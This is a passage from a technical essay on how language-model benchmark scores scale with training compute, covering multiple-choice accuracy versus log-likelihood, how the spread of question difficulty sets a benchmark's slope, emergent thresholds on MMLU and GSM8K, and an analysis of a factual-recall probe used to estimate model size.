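with separate values of E, B and α for each k. E sets the ceiling, which is e^(−E).

For one attempt at a GSM8K problem, E was about 2, which implies a ceiling of roughly 14%. Models with other recipes score far higher, so the benchmark itself can't be the cause of that ceiling. It may reflect Pythia's training data, or the difficulty of estimating a ceiling from models that nearly always fail. E fell to zero with about 100 attempts, and α rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with the most attempts, so pass rates depended more strongly on compute.

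To predict the largest Pythia model's pass rate from one attempt per problem, the researchers needed other models within about two orders of magnitude of its compute. The error in −log(pass rate) then levelled off at about 10%. For a true pass rate of 5%, an error of that size would give a prediction of 3.7% or 6.7%. Separate terms for parameters and tokens brought the points closer to the curve but did not clearly improve the prediction for the largest model. The closer fit is expected because Pythia models of all sizes trained on the same amount of text.

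### From the probability of the right answer to accuracy

Multiple-choice scores also depend on the wrong options, which adds a source of irregularity that free answers lack. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (June 2024). They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated, within each family, how strongly the result on each question correlated with training compute.

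An evaluator gets from a model's probabilities to its accuracy in several steps, and the correlation weakens along the way. These are the results for ARC-Challenge:

1. The starting point is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer. For about 90% of questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75.
2. Converting the logarithm back into a probability leaves the order of the models unchanged, so it has no effect on a rank correlation.
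3. Dividing by the total probability of all the options gives the right answer's share. Only about 40% of questions now had a correlation above 0.75.
4. The model gets the question right if the right answer has the largest share. Even fewer questions passed 0.75.

The large drop at step 3 occurs because more compute usually raises the probability of wrong options as well. All the options are plausible pieces of text on the same subject, and a better model expects such text more strongly. This invented question has four options:

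| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.0005 | 0.020 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Right answer's share | 50% | 31% |
| Result | correct | wrong |

A larger model can give the right answer ten times the probability that a smaller model does and still get the question wrong, because it gives a wrong option an even higher probability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation with compute, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

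Part of the drop at step 4 occurs because each result is now either a pass or a fail, which limits the rank correlation. Suppose compute determines the result perfectly, so that every model below some threshold fails a question and every model above it succeeds. If a fraction p of the models succeed, the rank correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.87 and falls to 0.52 if only 10% of the models succeed. Many questions would therefore miss the 0.75 mark even if their results had no irregularity. This limit does not apply to step 3, where the result is still a continuous number.

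Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts do not average out over a benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one or the reverse. But the Apple results, with an R² of 0.986 on five multiple-choice benchmarks, suggest that most of the irregularity does disappear from the total score when the recipe is fixed. The shifts could matter more between recipes. A corpus that makes one type of wrong option sound more natural would affect many questions in the same way, and averaging over questions would not remove that effect.

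Later work supports the idea that the probability of the right answer is more regular than accuracy. Heineman and colleagues measured bits per byte, which is the log-likelihood of the right answer adjusted for its length. Relative to the differences between models, it fluctuated much less than accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. Predictions for the 13-billion-parameter model also had a lower relative error in bits per byte than in accuracy on 73% of benchmarks. The error fell from 9.7% to 2.1% on ARC-Challenge and from 38.6% to 5.9% on GSM8K, but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test. A percentage error in bits per byte is not the same as one in accuracy, so the sizes of these changes are hard to interpret.

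A smooth log-likelihood doesn't guarantee a good forecast of accuracy, because converting one into the other can add error. When Krajewski and colleagues predicted log-likelihood from compute and then accuracy from log-likelihood for their own models, the relative error on the five multiple-choice benchmarks was more than 6%, compared with 2% when they predicted accuracy directly from compute.

### How common irregular trends are

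Apple's curves look much more orderly than the trends in a broader survey. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found a close linear fit in only 39% of cases. In the rest, some scores stayed flat before rising suddenly, and others fell as models improved. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment sometimes changed the trend completely.

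The 39% isn't the share of benchmarks that follow compute, because Lourie and colleagues related scores to pretraining loss and looked for a straight line after a transformation. If small models all score at the floor on a benchmark, it could fail that test even if scores rise steadily later. Krajewski and colleagues removed scores near the floor before fitting and chose twelve popular benchmarks, most of which their models could do. Their results therefore show how regular scores can be under favourable conditions.

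Data seems to affect the relation between loss and scores more than any other part of the recipe. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal pretraining loss have similar capabilities as long as their pretraining data are the same. This held across changes in size, training settings, architecture and tokenizer. A better architecture can still reach a given loss with less compute, so it would shift a model's position on a plot of scores against compute.

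### The recipe's share of the scatter

No study has separated the pooled scatter on each benchmark into the parts due to the recipe and to chance. Heineman and colleagues come closest, with a comparison of 25 training corpora at equal compute. They divide the gap between the best and worst models by the noise, and this ratio can be used to roughly estimate each part's share of the scatter on each benchmark.

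The highest and lowest of 25 draws from a bell curve differ by 3.9 standard deviations on average, so dividing the ratio by 3.9 gives the standard deviation between models as a multiple of the noise. On HellaSwag the ratio is 11.8, so the standard deviation between models is about 3 times that of the noise. Since variances add, noise accounts for 1/3², or 11%, of the variance between models, and the training data accounts for the other 89%.

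| Benchmark | Gap divided by noise | Share of variance from training data |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | about 98% |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | about 97% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | about 89% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | about 84% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | about 65% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | about 60% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | not measurable |

The noise between saved versions is a reasonable proxy for the difference between two complete runs. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 further models with about 1 billion parameters on one corpus, ten with different starting values and ten with the data in a different order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these models also varied more between saved versions, with an R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order.

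The recipe can account for a high share of the variance even when the scatter is small. HellaSwag scores, for example, differ little between corpora, but the noise is smaller still. On TriviaQA, the recipe accounts for nearly all the variance partly because the test is so precise. The recipe's share should usually be higher in a pooled plot than in the table, because developers also differ in architecture, preparation for the test and post-training. Errors in the compute estimates would lower that share.

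The data effects also persist as models grow on most of these benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues ranked pairs of corpora using models with 150 million parameters. The order matched that of models with about 1 billion parameters for 93% of pairs on ARC-Easy, 89% on MMLU, 83% on ARC-Challenge and 74% on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA it matched for only 68%, so a corpus that gives small models an advantage in factual recall often doesn't do the same for larger ones. On GSM8K it matched for 46%, which is no better than chance.

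GSM8K requires larger models and a different calculation. Among the older base models in the fine-tuning study, compute alone had an R² of 0.515, which corresponds to a scatter of about 1 order of magnitude if those models were spread over the usual range. Apple's error with a fixed recipe was 0.2 orders of magnitude. Squaring the ratio of the two attributes about 4% of the variance to the benchmark itself and 96% to everything that differs between developers. The 96% is probably too high, because the pooled fit applied a straight line to a curve that bends.

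Giving those models the same fine-tuning yields a lower figure. Unexplained variance fell from 48.5% to 14.3% on GSM8K, a drop of about 70%, and from 36.8% to 5.0% on MMLU, a drop of 86%. Some of each drop comes from the straighter curve, but fine-tuning also leaves many differences between recipes unchanged. The recipe probably accounts for between two thirds and nearly all of the pooled scatter on GSM8K, and for more than four fifths on MMLU.

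## How the mix of questions sets slope, span and scatter

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so its curve against compute is the average of the curves for the individual questions. Models may go from almost always getting an easy question wrong to almost always getting it right at a thousandth of the compute that a hard question needs. How widely the questions differ in the compute they need largely determines the benchmark's slope and span. Averaging also hides much of the scatter in scores on particular subjects or tasks.

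### From question curves to a benchmark curve

Suppose a benchmark has seven equally large groups of questions, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. Scores on each group follow a logistic curve with k = 4, and the groups' midpoints lie one order of magnitude apart, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOPs. Each group has a span of 1.1 orders of magnitude and a maximum slope of 100 points per tenfold increase in compute. But each group makes up only a seventh of the benchmark, so the overall score rises by about 14 points per tenfold increase and takes seven orders of magnitude to go from 2% to 98%.

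Moving the groups closer together makes the benchmark steeper, even though the curve for each group keeps its shape:

| Distance between midpoints, orders of magnitude | Slope near the middle | Span (10% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all groups equally hard) | 100 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 1 | about 14 | 5.7 |

Real questions don't fall into neat groups. If their midpoints follow a bell curve with standard deviation v, and each question has a span of w, the benchmark's span is roughly

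span ≈ √(w² + (2.56 × v)²)

A benchmark that spans 4.5 orders of magnitude could therefore consist of questions that each rise within 1.1 orders of magnitude, if v is about 1.7.

A wide mix of questions lowers the slope without necessarily adding scatter in compute terms. Suppose a better recipe has the same effect on every question as 0.3 orders of magnitude more compute. It lifts a model from 50% to 77% on a single group of questions, but adds only about 4 points on the whole benchmark, where the midpoints are one order of magnitude apart. Both residuals correspond to the same 0.3 orders of magnitude. Sampling error in points, however, depends on the number of questions and not on the slope. With 1,000 questions, it is about 1.6 points at a score of 50%, which corresponds to 0.02 orders of magnitude on the single group and 0.11 on the whole benchmark. A benchmark with a wide mix therefore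 needs more questions to keep sampling error equally small in compute terms.

Ho and colleagues include this effect in the model with which Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that is larger when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty. The researchers estimated all three from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using data on the models' training compute.

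They then related capability to compute with C = k × ln(compute) + b. Substituting this into the first formula gives the span in orders of magnitude:

span = 1.91 / (k × α)

Within three families of Llama models, k averaged 0.168, so a benchmark with an α of 3 would have a span of 3.8. Across all models with known compute, k was 0.22, which shortens the span to 2.9. Models with more compute tend to be newer and have better training recipes, so a pooled plot makes every benchmark look steeper than it would if only compute changed. The estimate of k is also quite uncertain, since it was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which would give the same benchmark a span of 3.2 or 5.3.

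α is hard to compare between benchmarks with different floors, because the formula allows scores from 0% to 100%. A test with two options can't fall much below 50%, so its α comes out too low. It is also unclear from the data how difficulty is distributed within each benchmark. Evenly spaced midpoints produce a nearly straight rise, while midpoints distributed in a bell curve produce an S-shaped one. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, R² only rose from 0.864 to 0.868.

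### Where each benchmark rises

The curves Krajewski and colleagues fitted to Apple's models give spans for several benchmarks under a single recipe. The first five rows of the table come from solving their formula for compute at 10%, 50% and 90% of the way from floor to 100%. The span is then 1.34 / α, where α is now the exponent in −log(Q) = A / C^α. The MMLU row is a rough estimate from models by many developers, with an assumed ceiling of 90%. Compute is in powers of ten, so 22 means 10²² FLOPs.

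| Benchmark | Format | 10% of the way | Halfway | 90% of the way | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | free answer with working | 20.7 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | cloze | 19.0 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | free answer | 20.1 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 6.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | cloze | 20.2 | 23.0 | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| ARC-Easy | cloze | 18.1 | 20.9 | 25.4 | 7.3 |
| MMLU | multiple choice | about 22 | 23–24 | about 25 | about 3 |

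Apple's largest models used 10^22.6 FLOPs, so all the figures in the 90% column are extrapolations. The ARC-Challenge figure lies almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The shape of the curve makes this worse, because it puts 61% of every span in the upper half. The distance from 10% to halfway is more reliable. It is 1.4 orders of magnitude for GSM8K, 1.8 for HellaSwag, 2.5 for TriviaQA and 2.8 for both parts of ARC, so the benchmarks stay in almost the same order.

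HellaSwag's span also depends on its ceiling. The span shrinks from 4.7 to about 3.8, close to GSM8K's, if it is measured from the floor to the 91% ceiling that Krajewski and colleagues estimated instead of to 100%. For ARC-Challenge, TriviaQA and GSM8K, the estimated ceiling stayed at 100%, probably because the models were too weak to reveal a lower one.

GPT-4 provides a rough check on the upper ends of Apple's curves. In 2023 OpenAI reported scores of 95.3% on HellaSwag, 92.0% on GSM8K and 96.3% on ARC-Challenge, and outside estimates put the model's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. At that compute, the curves give 97%, 96% and 82%. The first two are close, although GPT-4 had a different recipe and some of the agreement may be luck. The 14-point gap on ARC-Challenge is probably due largely to the format, since strong models do far better on ARC when they can see all the options.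 ARC-Challenge's span of seven orders of magnitude therefore applies only to the cloze format.

The way people wrote and selected the questions may explain the differences in span. GSM8K's problems all use elementary arithmetic and vary mainly in the number of steps. The filtering of HellaSwag's wrong endings removed many of the easiest items. ARC covers seven school grades, and TriviaQA's facts range from ones found on thousands of web pages to ones found on hardly any. Nobody has checked this explanation by measuring each question's midpoint, and a long span could also mean that scores on individual questions rise slowly.

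The lower end of a benchmark's span, where scores start to rise above the floor, depends on the training recipe. GSM8K scores start to rise at about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in Apple's series, but at about 20 times as much compute in the Delphi series. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions lowers MMLU's starting point by 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would lengthen its span from about 3 orders of magnitude to more than 4.

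BBH has no single starting point because its tasks have different floors, and scores rise above them at different levels of compute. Its attainable boundary is a little over halfway up at 10²⁴ FLOPs. By early 2025, leading models had almost perfect scores on many of its tasks, so Kazemi and colleagues built a harder version.

Leading models neared the ceiling on the other older benchmarks even sooner. GPT-4 came within half a point of the human score on HellaSwag in 2023, and leading models' MMLU scores had levelled off by 2024. None of these five benchmarks can still separate the strongest models. Even small models now also score close to the maximum on MATH Level 5. A curve of score against compute, fitted to today's leading models on any of these benchmarks, would be almost flat.

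### Benchmarks that start with a flat stretch

Scores on some benchmarks stay at the floor for a long time before they rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) sorted benchmarks by this property, using pretraining loss in place of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested each model about every 43 billion tokens.

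Models of different sizes scored about the same at equal loss. Scores on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and RACE (a reading test) improved from the start as the loss fell. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K, C-Eval (a Chinese counterpart of MMLU) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The table gives the strength of the correlation between loss and score, where 1 is a perfect relation.

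| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Straight-line correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| HellaSwag | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| RACE | 0.977 | 0.963 |
| GSM8K | 0.975 | 0.874 |
| MMLU | 0.804 | 0.903 |

GSM8K's rank correlation is nearly as high as RACE's, so lower loss almost always meant a higher GSM8K score. GSM8K's straight-line correlation is lower because the curve bends. MMLU has the lowest rank correlation of the five, probably because scores near 25% go up and down by chance. On GSM8K, a model that can't solve the problems scores close to zero almost every time, so chance affects its score less.

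MMLU has the same threshold as GSM8K, even though most of its questions test knowledge, as TriviaQA's do. The distinction between recall and reasoning therefore doesn't explain why some benchmarks improve steadily and others don't. Du and colleagues suggest that the explanation is difficulty. The multiple-choice format alone can't account for MMLU's flat stretch in these models, because scores rose from the start on RACE, which also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt. But RACE's passages contain the information needed to answer its questions, and the format could still contribute when the questions are also hard.

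The flat stretch also remained when the researchers replaced MMLU accuracy with the probability of the right option. The Brier score, a squared error, did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve that score without knowing more, just by becoming less confident. A model that confidently picks one of four options at random gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option a probability of 25% gets 0.75.

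The loss threshold of 2.2 can't be converted into a universal amount of compute, because it applies to one corpus and one tokenizer, both of which affect the loss. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each using at most 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs, and all of them stayed near chance on MMLU and GSM8K. That is consistent with where MMLU scores start to rise in the pooled regression, but Apple's models scored well above the floor on GSM8K with a third of that compute.

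A flat average doesn't mean that nothing changes. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. They measured difficulty by how much probability the weaker models, those below about 10^22.5 FLOPs, gave to the right option. On the easiest questions, performance first rose with compute, then fell, then rose for good. On the hardest, it first fell and later rose. The opposite movements roughly cancelled, as in this invented example with two equally large halves:

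| Training compute | Easy half | Hard half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 10²² | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 10²³ | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions started to rise for the second time. The same pattern appeared to varying degrees on five BIG-bench tasks, including arithmetic, questions in Persian and questions about Hindu mythology.

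Wu and Lo attribute the fall on hard questions to a tempting wrong approach that models learn first. One of the hardest MMLU questions asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The weaker models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question lacked the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses. Wu and Lo suggest that the dip on easy questions comes from double descent, a known pattern in which a model's error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows.

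Small models' tendency to answer A could also produce part of the pattern. One of the easiest questions is what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. The right answer is A, 90%, and the weaker models' average probabilities fall steadily from 0.44 for A to 0.09 for D. This may reflect the tendency to answer A more than any knowledge of 1930s opinion. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always picks A scores 25% overall, with 100% on the questions where A is right and 0% on the rest. If the tendency grew and then faded with compute, it would therefore move scores on "easy" and "hard" questions in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

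Wu and Lo used the split to forecast the later rise. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the threshold, then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. This captured the rise on MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions. But they located each threshold by eye on a plot that included the stronger models, so the forecasts relied partly on the results they were meant to predict. Someone with results from only the weaker models would not know where to end the fit.

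### Scatter hidden by the average

The average over MMLU's 57 subjects can follow a smooth curve while scores on some of the subjects scatter widely. Krajewski and colleagues provide some evidence for this in a table of R² values for individual subjects. Each value measures how well a model's accuracy on one subject predicts its accuracy on MMLU as a whole, not how well compute predicts accuracy on that subject.

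| MMLU subject | Questions | R² with overall MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 201 | 0.99 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 0.99 |
| US foreign policy | 100 | 0.97 |
| Elementary mathematics | 378 | 0.90 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.76 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.52 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 0.50 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 0.40 |
| Global facts | 100 | 0.24 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 0.00 |

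Most subjects that depend on facts are near the top, including all the history subjects at 0.96 or above. Subjects that require calculation or formal reasoning tend to have lower values. One exception is global facts, which covers figures such as populations and survey results but has the second-lowest value. The pattern therefore seems to give only limited support to the idea that recall is more regular than reasoning.

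Sampling error could produce many of the low values. With 100 questions and a score of 35%, the standard error is 4.8 points, of which about 3.4 are specific to each model. Overall MMLU accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across Apple's models. If accuracy on a subject rises a third as fast as overall accuracy, the real differences between models on that subject have a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, and R² would be

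3.3² / (3.3² + 3.4²) = 0.48

That is close to the value for abstract algebra, even with no irregularity in the models' ability. A subject whose scores rise a fifth as fast would have an R² of about 0.25, like global facts. US foreign policy also has only 100 questions, but a steep rise in scores could explain its high R². The subjects with low values may therefore be those on which Apple's models had barely started to improve.

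Professional law has 1,534 questions, so its standard error is only about 1.2 points, and even a slow rise should have produced a visible correlation. A value of exactly 0.0000 suggests that the fitting procedure failed and returned a constant, so the result is weak evidence that legal knowledge is unrelated to general ability.

BBH averages in the same way across 23 tasks, which differ more than MMLU's subjects do. A task that jumps from 0% to 100% within a tenfold increase in compute adds only 4.3 points to the average. Tasks with two possible answers add less, because guessing already scores 50%. Tasks have fewer than 300 questions on average, so a score of 50% on one task has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 0.6 points for the whole benchmark.

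How much scatter the average removes depends on whether a model that does unusually well on one task also does unusually well on the others. If each of n tasks has a typical residual of σ, and the residuals on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the typical residual of the average is

σ × √(1/n + ρ × (n − 1)/n)

If each of BBH's 23 tasks has a residual of 10 points, their average has a residual of 2.1 points when the tasks' residuals are uncorrelated, but 5.7 points when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.3. Extra training on tracking swapped objects, for instance, affects one task and barely changes the average, while a generally better training recipe raises most task scores and therefore the average too. A close fit for BBH as a whole therefore doesn't establish that its individual reasoning tasks follow compute closely.

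Gains on single tasks can look unpredictable. Some tasks in BIG-bench, the larger collection that supplied BBH's tasks, improve gradually, while others improve abruptly. A 2022 comparison of published scores for DeepMind's Gopher models found a correlation of about zero between a task's gain from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters and its gain from there to 280 billion. This was true of both BIG-bench tasks and MMLU subjects. For Google's PaLM models, the R² between a BIG-bench task's gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters and its gain from 62 to 540 billion was 0.04.

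Critics replied that many of these tasks have only about 100 questions and that the smaller models were mostly guessing. Noise has a particular effect here because the middle model's score enters both gains. A lucky result for that model makes the first gain larger and the second one smaller by the same amount. If σ² is the variance of the noise in each score,

covariance of measured gains = covariance of true gains − σ²

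If scores were pure noise, the correlation between tasks' improvements at the first and second steps would be −0.5. A correlation near zero therefore implies that tasks that improved at the first step had an underlying tendency to improve at the second, just strong enough to offset the noise. Among the smallest Gopher models, the correlation was negative, as one would expect if their scores came mostly from chance.

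Noise may not be the whole explanation, since it would be odd for two opposing effects to cancel so exactly in several sets of models. Steep curves could also contribute. Going from 7 to 280 billion parameters is a 40-fold increase, and a task whose score rises within about one order of magnitude can make most of its improvement in a single step of that size. It would then have little left to gain at the next step, even if its curve were perfectly smooth. Three model sizes are too few to distinguish such a curve from noise.

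## Why factual recall follows model size closely

When the training recipe is fixed, TriviaQA scores rise steadily with compute, without the long flat stretch at the start of the MMLU and GSM8K curves. The usual explanation is that a model must store each fact separately, and larger models have room for more facts.

A model that has never read the founding year of Hunan Normal University can't work it out from other knowledge. It can narrow the answer to a plausible period, but picking one year out of about 500 still takes about 9 bits of information, because 2⁹ is 512. But a model that has learned a method for arithmetic can apply it to new problems, and better training can fit the same method into fewer parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls facts like the founding year incompressible and built a test from them to estimate the size of models whose developers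 don't disclose it.

### Storage and frequency

Researchers measure storage capacity by training models on data with a known information content. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used collections of simple facts, such as the capital of a country, and found that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that GPT-style models stopped memorising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The second figure covers everything a model memorises, while the first covers facts it can use in its answers.

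At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But Qwen 2.5 7B answered only about 1% of the most obscure questions in Li's test, and many of those concern subjects that have Wikipedia pages. So the storage limit alone can't explain what real models know. They also train on a huge amount of other text, in which a rare fact may appear only a few times.

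A small number of facts appear very often in text and most appear hardly at all. If facts are ranked by frequency, the frequency of the fact at rank k is roughly proportional to k^(−a). Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated an a of 1.23 from about 65,000 concepts in scholarly publications. Suppose that a model retains the most frequent facts and that the number it retains is proportional to its parameter count, N. Then

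frequency of the rarest fact retained ∝ N^(−a)

Ten times as many parameters would lower this frequency threshold by a factor of 10^1.23, or about 17. If a benchmark's questions are spread evenly over the logarithm of frequency, each tenfold increase in size lets the model answer the same number of additional questions, so the score rises linearly with the logarithm of parameter count.

The score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of N only for some choices of questions. If a benchmark's facts were picked at random from everything in the text, nearly all the questions would be very obscure, and the score would rise in proportion to N instead. Li derives the straight line from the power law alone, arguing that the number of facts above a frequency threshold grows logarithmically. That number in fact grows as a power of the threshold, so the derivation also requires questions spread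 evenly from common to obscure facts.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven equal tiers. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. Most of the harder ones come from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and from records of computer science researchers. Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into tiers. A question is in tier 3, for example, if Qwen3 32B answered it correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B did not. No reference model could answer the questions in tier 7.

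After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The fit has an R² of 0.910. The table shows how much the score on each tier rises when parameters increase tenfold.

| Tier | Example | Size of the reference model | Points per tenfold increase |
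|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | capital of Norway | 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | composer of the Enigma Variations | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | founding year of Hunan Normal University | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | unpublished (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7.7 |
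| 7 | country in which Tadekho Hill lies | none | 2.2 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven tier scores, so its slope is the average of the seven tier slopes, 111.1 / 7 = 15.9. The slope is low on tier 1 because most models already answer nearly every question correctly, and on tier 7 because even the largest models answer very few correctly. Averaging the tiers' S-shaped curves produces a nearly straight line, as on other benchmarks with a wide mix of questions.

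Individual models still scatter noticeably around the trend. Li's 90% prediction interval for a model's size extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. If the residuals are normally distributed, the typical residual is about a factor of two in parameter count (0.31 orders of magnitude), which is equivalent to about 5 points of score.

### What the design of the test contributes

The choice of reference models largely determines the slope and straightness of the line. Each tier is worth a seventh of the score, or 14.3 points. If each of the five open-weight reference models knew only its own tier and the easier ones, they would score 14%, 29%, 43%, 57% and 71%, and a line through those scores would rise about 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Their actual scores were 17%, 34%, 47%, 55% and 74%. A slope near 15.9 therefore mostly reflects the choice of reference models. But that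 choice doesn't determine how closely dozens of other models follow the line.

The way Li selected questions also favours a close fit. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a larger reference model had missed them and a smaller one had answered them correctly. Ambiguous wording or a disputed answer can cause this, but so can a difference in training data, if the smaller model's data covered something that the larger model's did not. Removing these questions therefore hides some of the effect of the training recipe. Li also refitted the line leaving out one model at a time and got almost the same R², 0.907, but this check can't detect the problem because every fit uses the filtered questions.

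The main fit also excludes models that refused to answer unusually often or that post-training had damaged. In a separate fit to 100 open-weight models with known release dates, model size had an R² of 0.815, which leaves about twice as much variance unexplained as in the main fit.

The scoring rule also affects the fit. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reproduced an earlier version of the study, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Contrary to the paper's description, the code raised negative tier scores to zero, which helped small models because they guess a lot. When they stopped raising negative scores to zero and removed 131 flawed questions, R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the estimated size of GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion.

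In a reply, Li wrote that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the scoring settings had been the ones with the highest R². The revised version doesn't penalize wrong answers, so it doesn't need the adjustment. Li has since tried a range of penalties and adjustments on the 93 models, and R² ranges from 0.72 to 0.94. Heavy penalties lower R² partly because developers differ in how much they train their models to decline questions they can't answer. On the hardest three tiers, GPT-4.1 almost always guessed at such questions, while Claude models mostly declined them.

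When errors carry no penalty, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so the benchmark understates the factual recall of cautious models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. The older model refused 15% of tier 5 questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li attributes most of the drop in score to refusals, though they make it impossible to check how many of those questions the newer model could have answered. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60% when it answered directly and 77% when it reasoned first, a larger difference than the line predicts for a tenfold increase in parameters. This is an extreme case, since reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average across 30 such comparisons.

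### Changes over time and other benchmarks

If better training recipes improved factual recall, newer models should score higher on it than older models of the same size. Li added release date to the regression and found a gain of 0.13 points per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The densing law, an earlier claim that the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves about every 3.5 months, would imply a gain of 1.29 points per month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated this part of the analysis with separate terms for each developer, without the reference models and with both versions of the scoring. Their estimates all stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero.

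The interval rules out the densing law for this kind of knowledge, but it allows for a modest improvement. A gain of 0.33 points per month would add 4 points in a year, about as much as nearly doubling the number of parameters. Newer models in several families also refuse to answer more often, which could hide some improvement.

Li then compared four other benchmarks, using scores that developers had published. One was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI.

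| Benchmark | Gain at fixed size, points per month | R² with log parameters | R² of Li's test on the same models | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.99 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 25 |
| MMLU | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 30 |
| SimpleQA | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 10 |

Benchmarks whose scores rise faster at fixed model size track size less closely, partly because of those gains. If the release dates in a sample have a standard deviation of six months, a gain of 1.99 points per month adds a scatter of about 12 points to a plot against size alone, while a gain of 0.03 points per month adds about 0.2. MMLU consists mostly of knowledge questions, but its scores also rose at fixed size. Preparation for its multiple-choice format could account for much of that rise, since giving every model the same fine-tuning removed the advantage of newer models in the earlier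 comparison of 56 base models.

These comparisons are less reliable than the R² values make them look. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for SimpleQA's R² runs from about 0.64 to 0.98, which includes the values for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Developers also choose which scores to publish and how to run the tests, whereas Li ran the new test the same way on every model. GPQA Diamond is a short test, so sampling error weakens its fit too.

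### Recall of scholarly references

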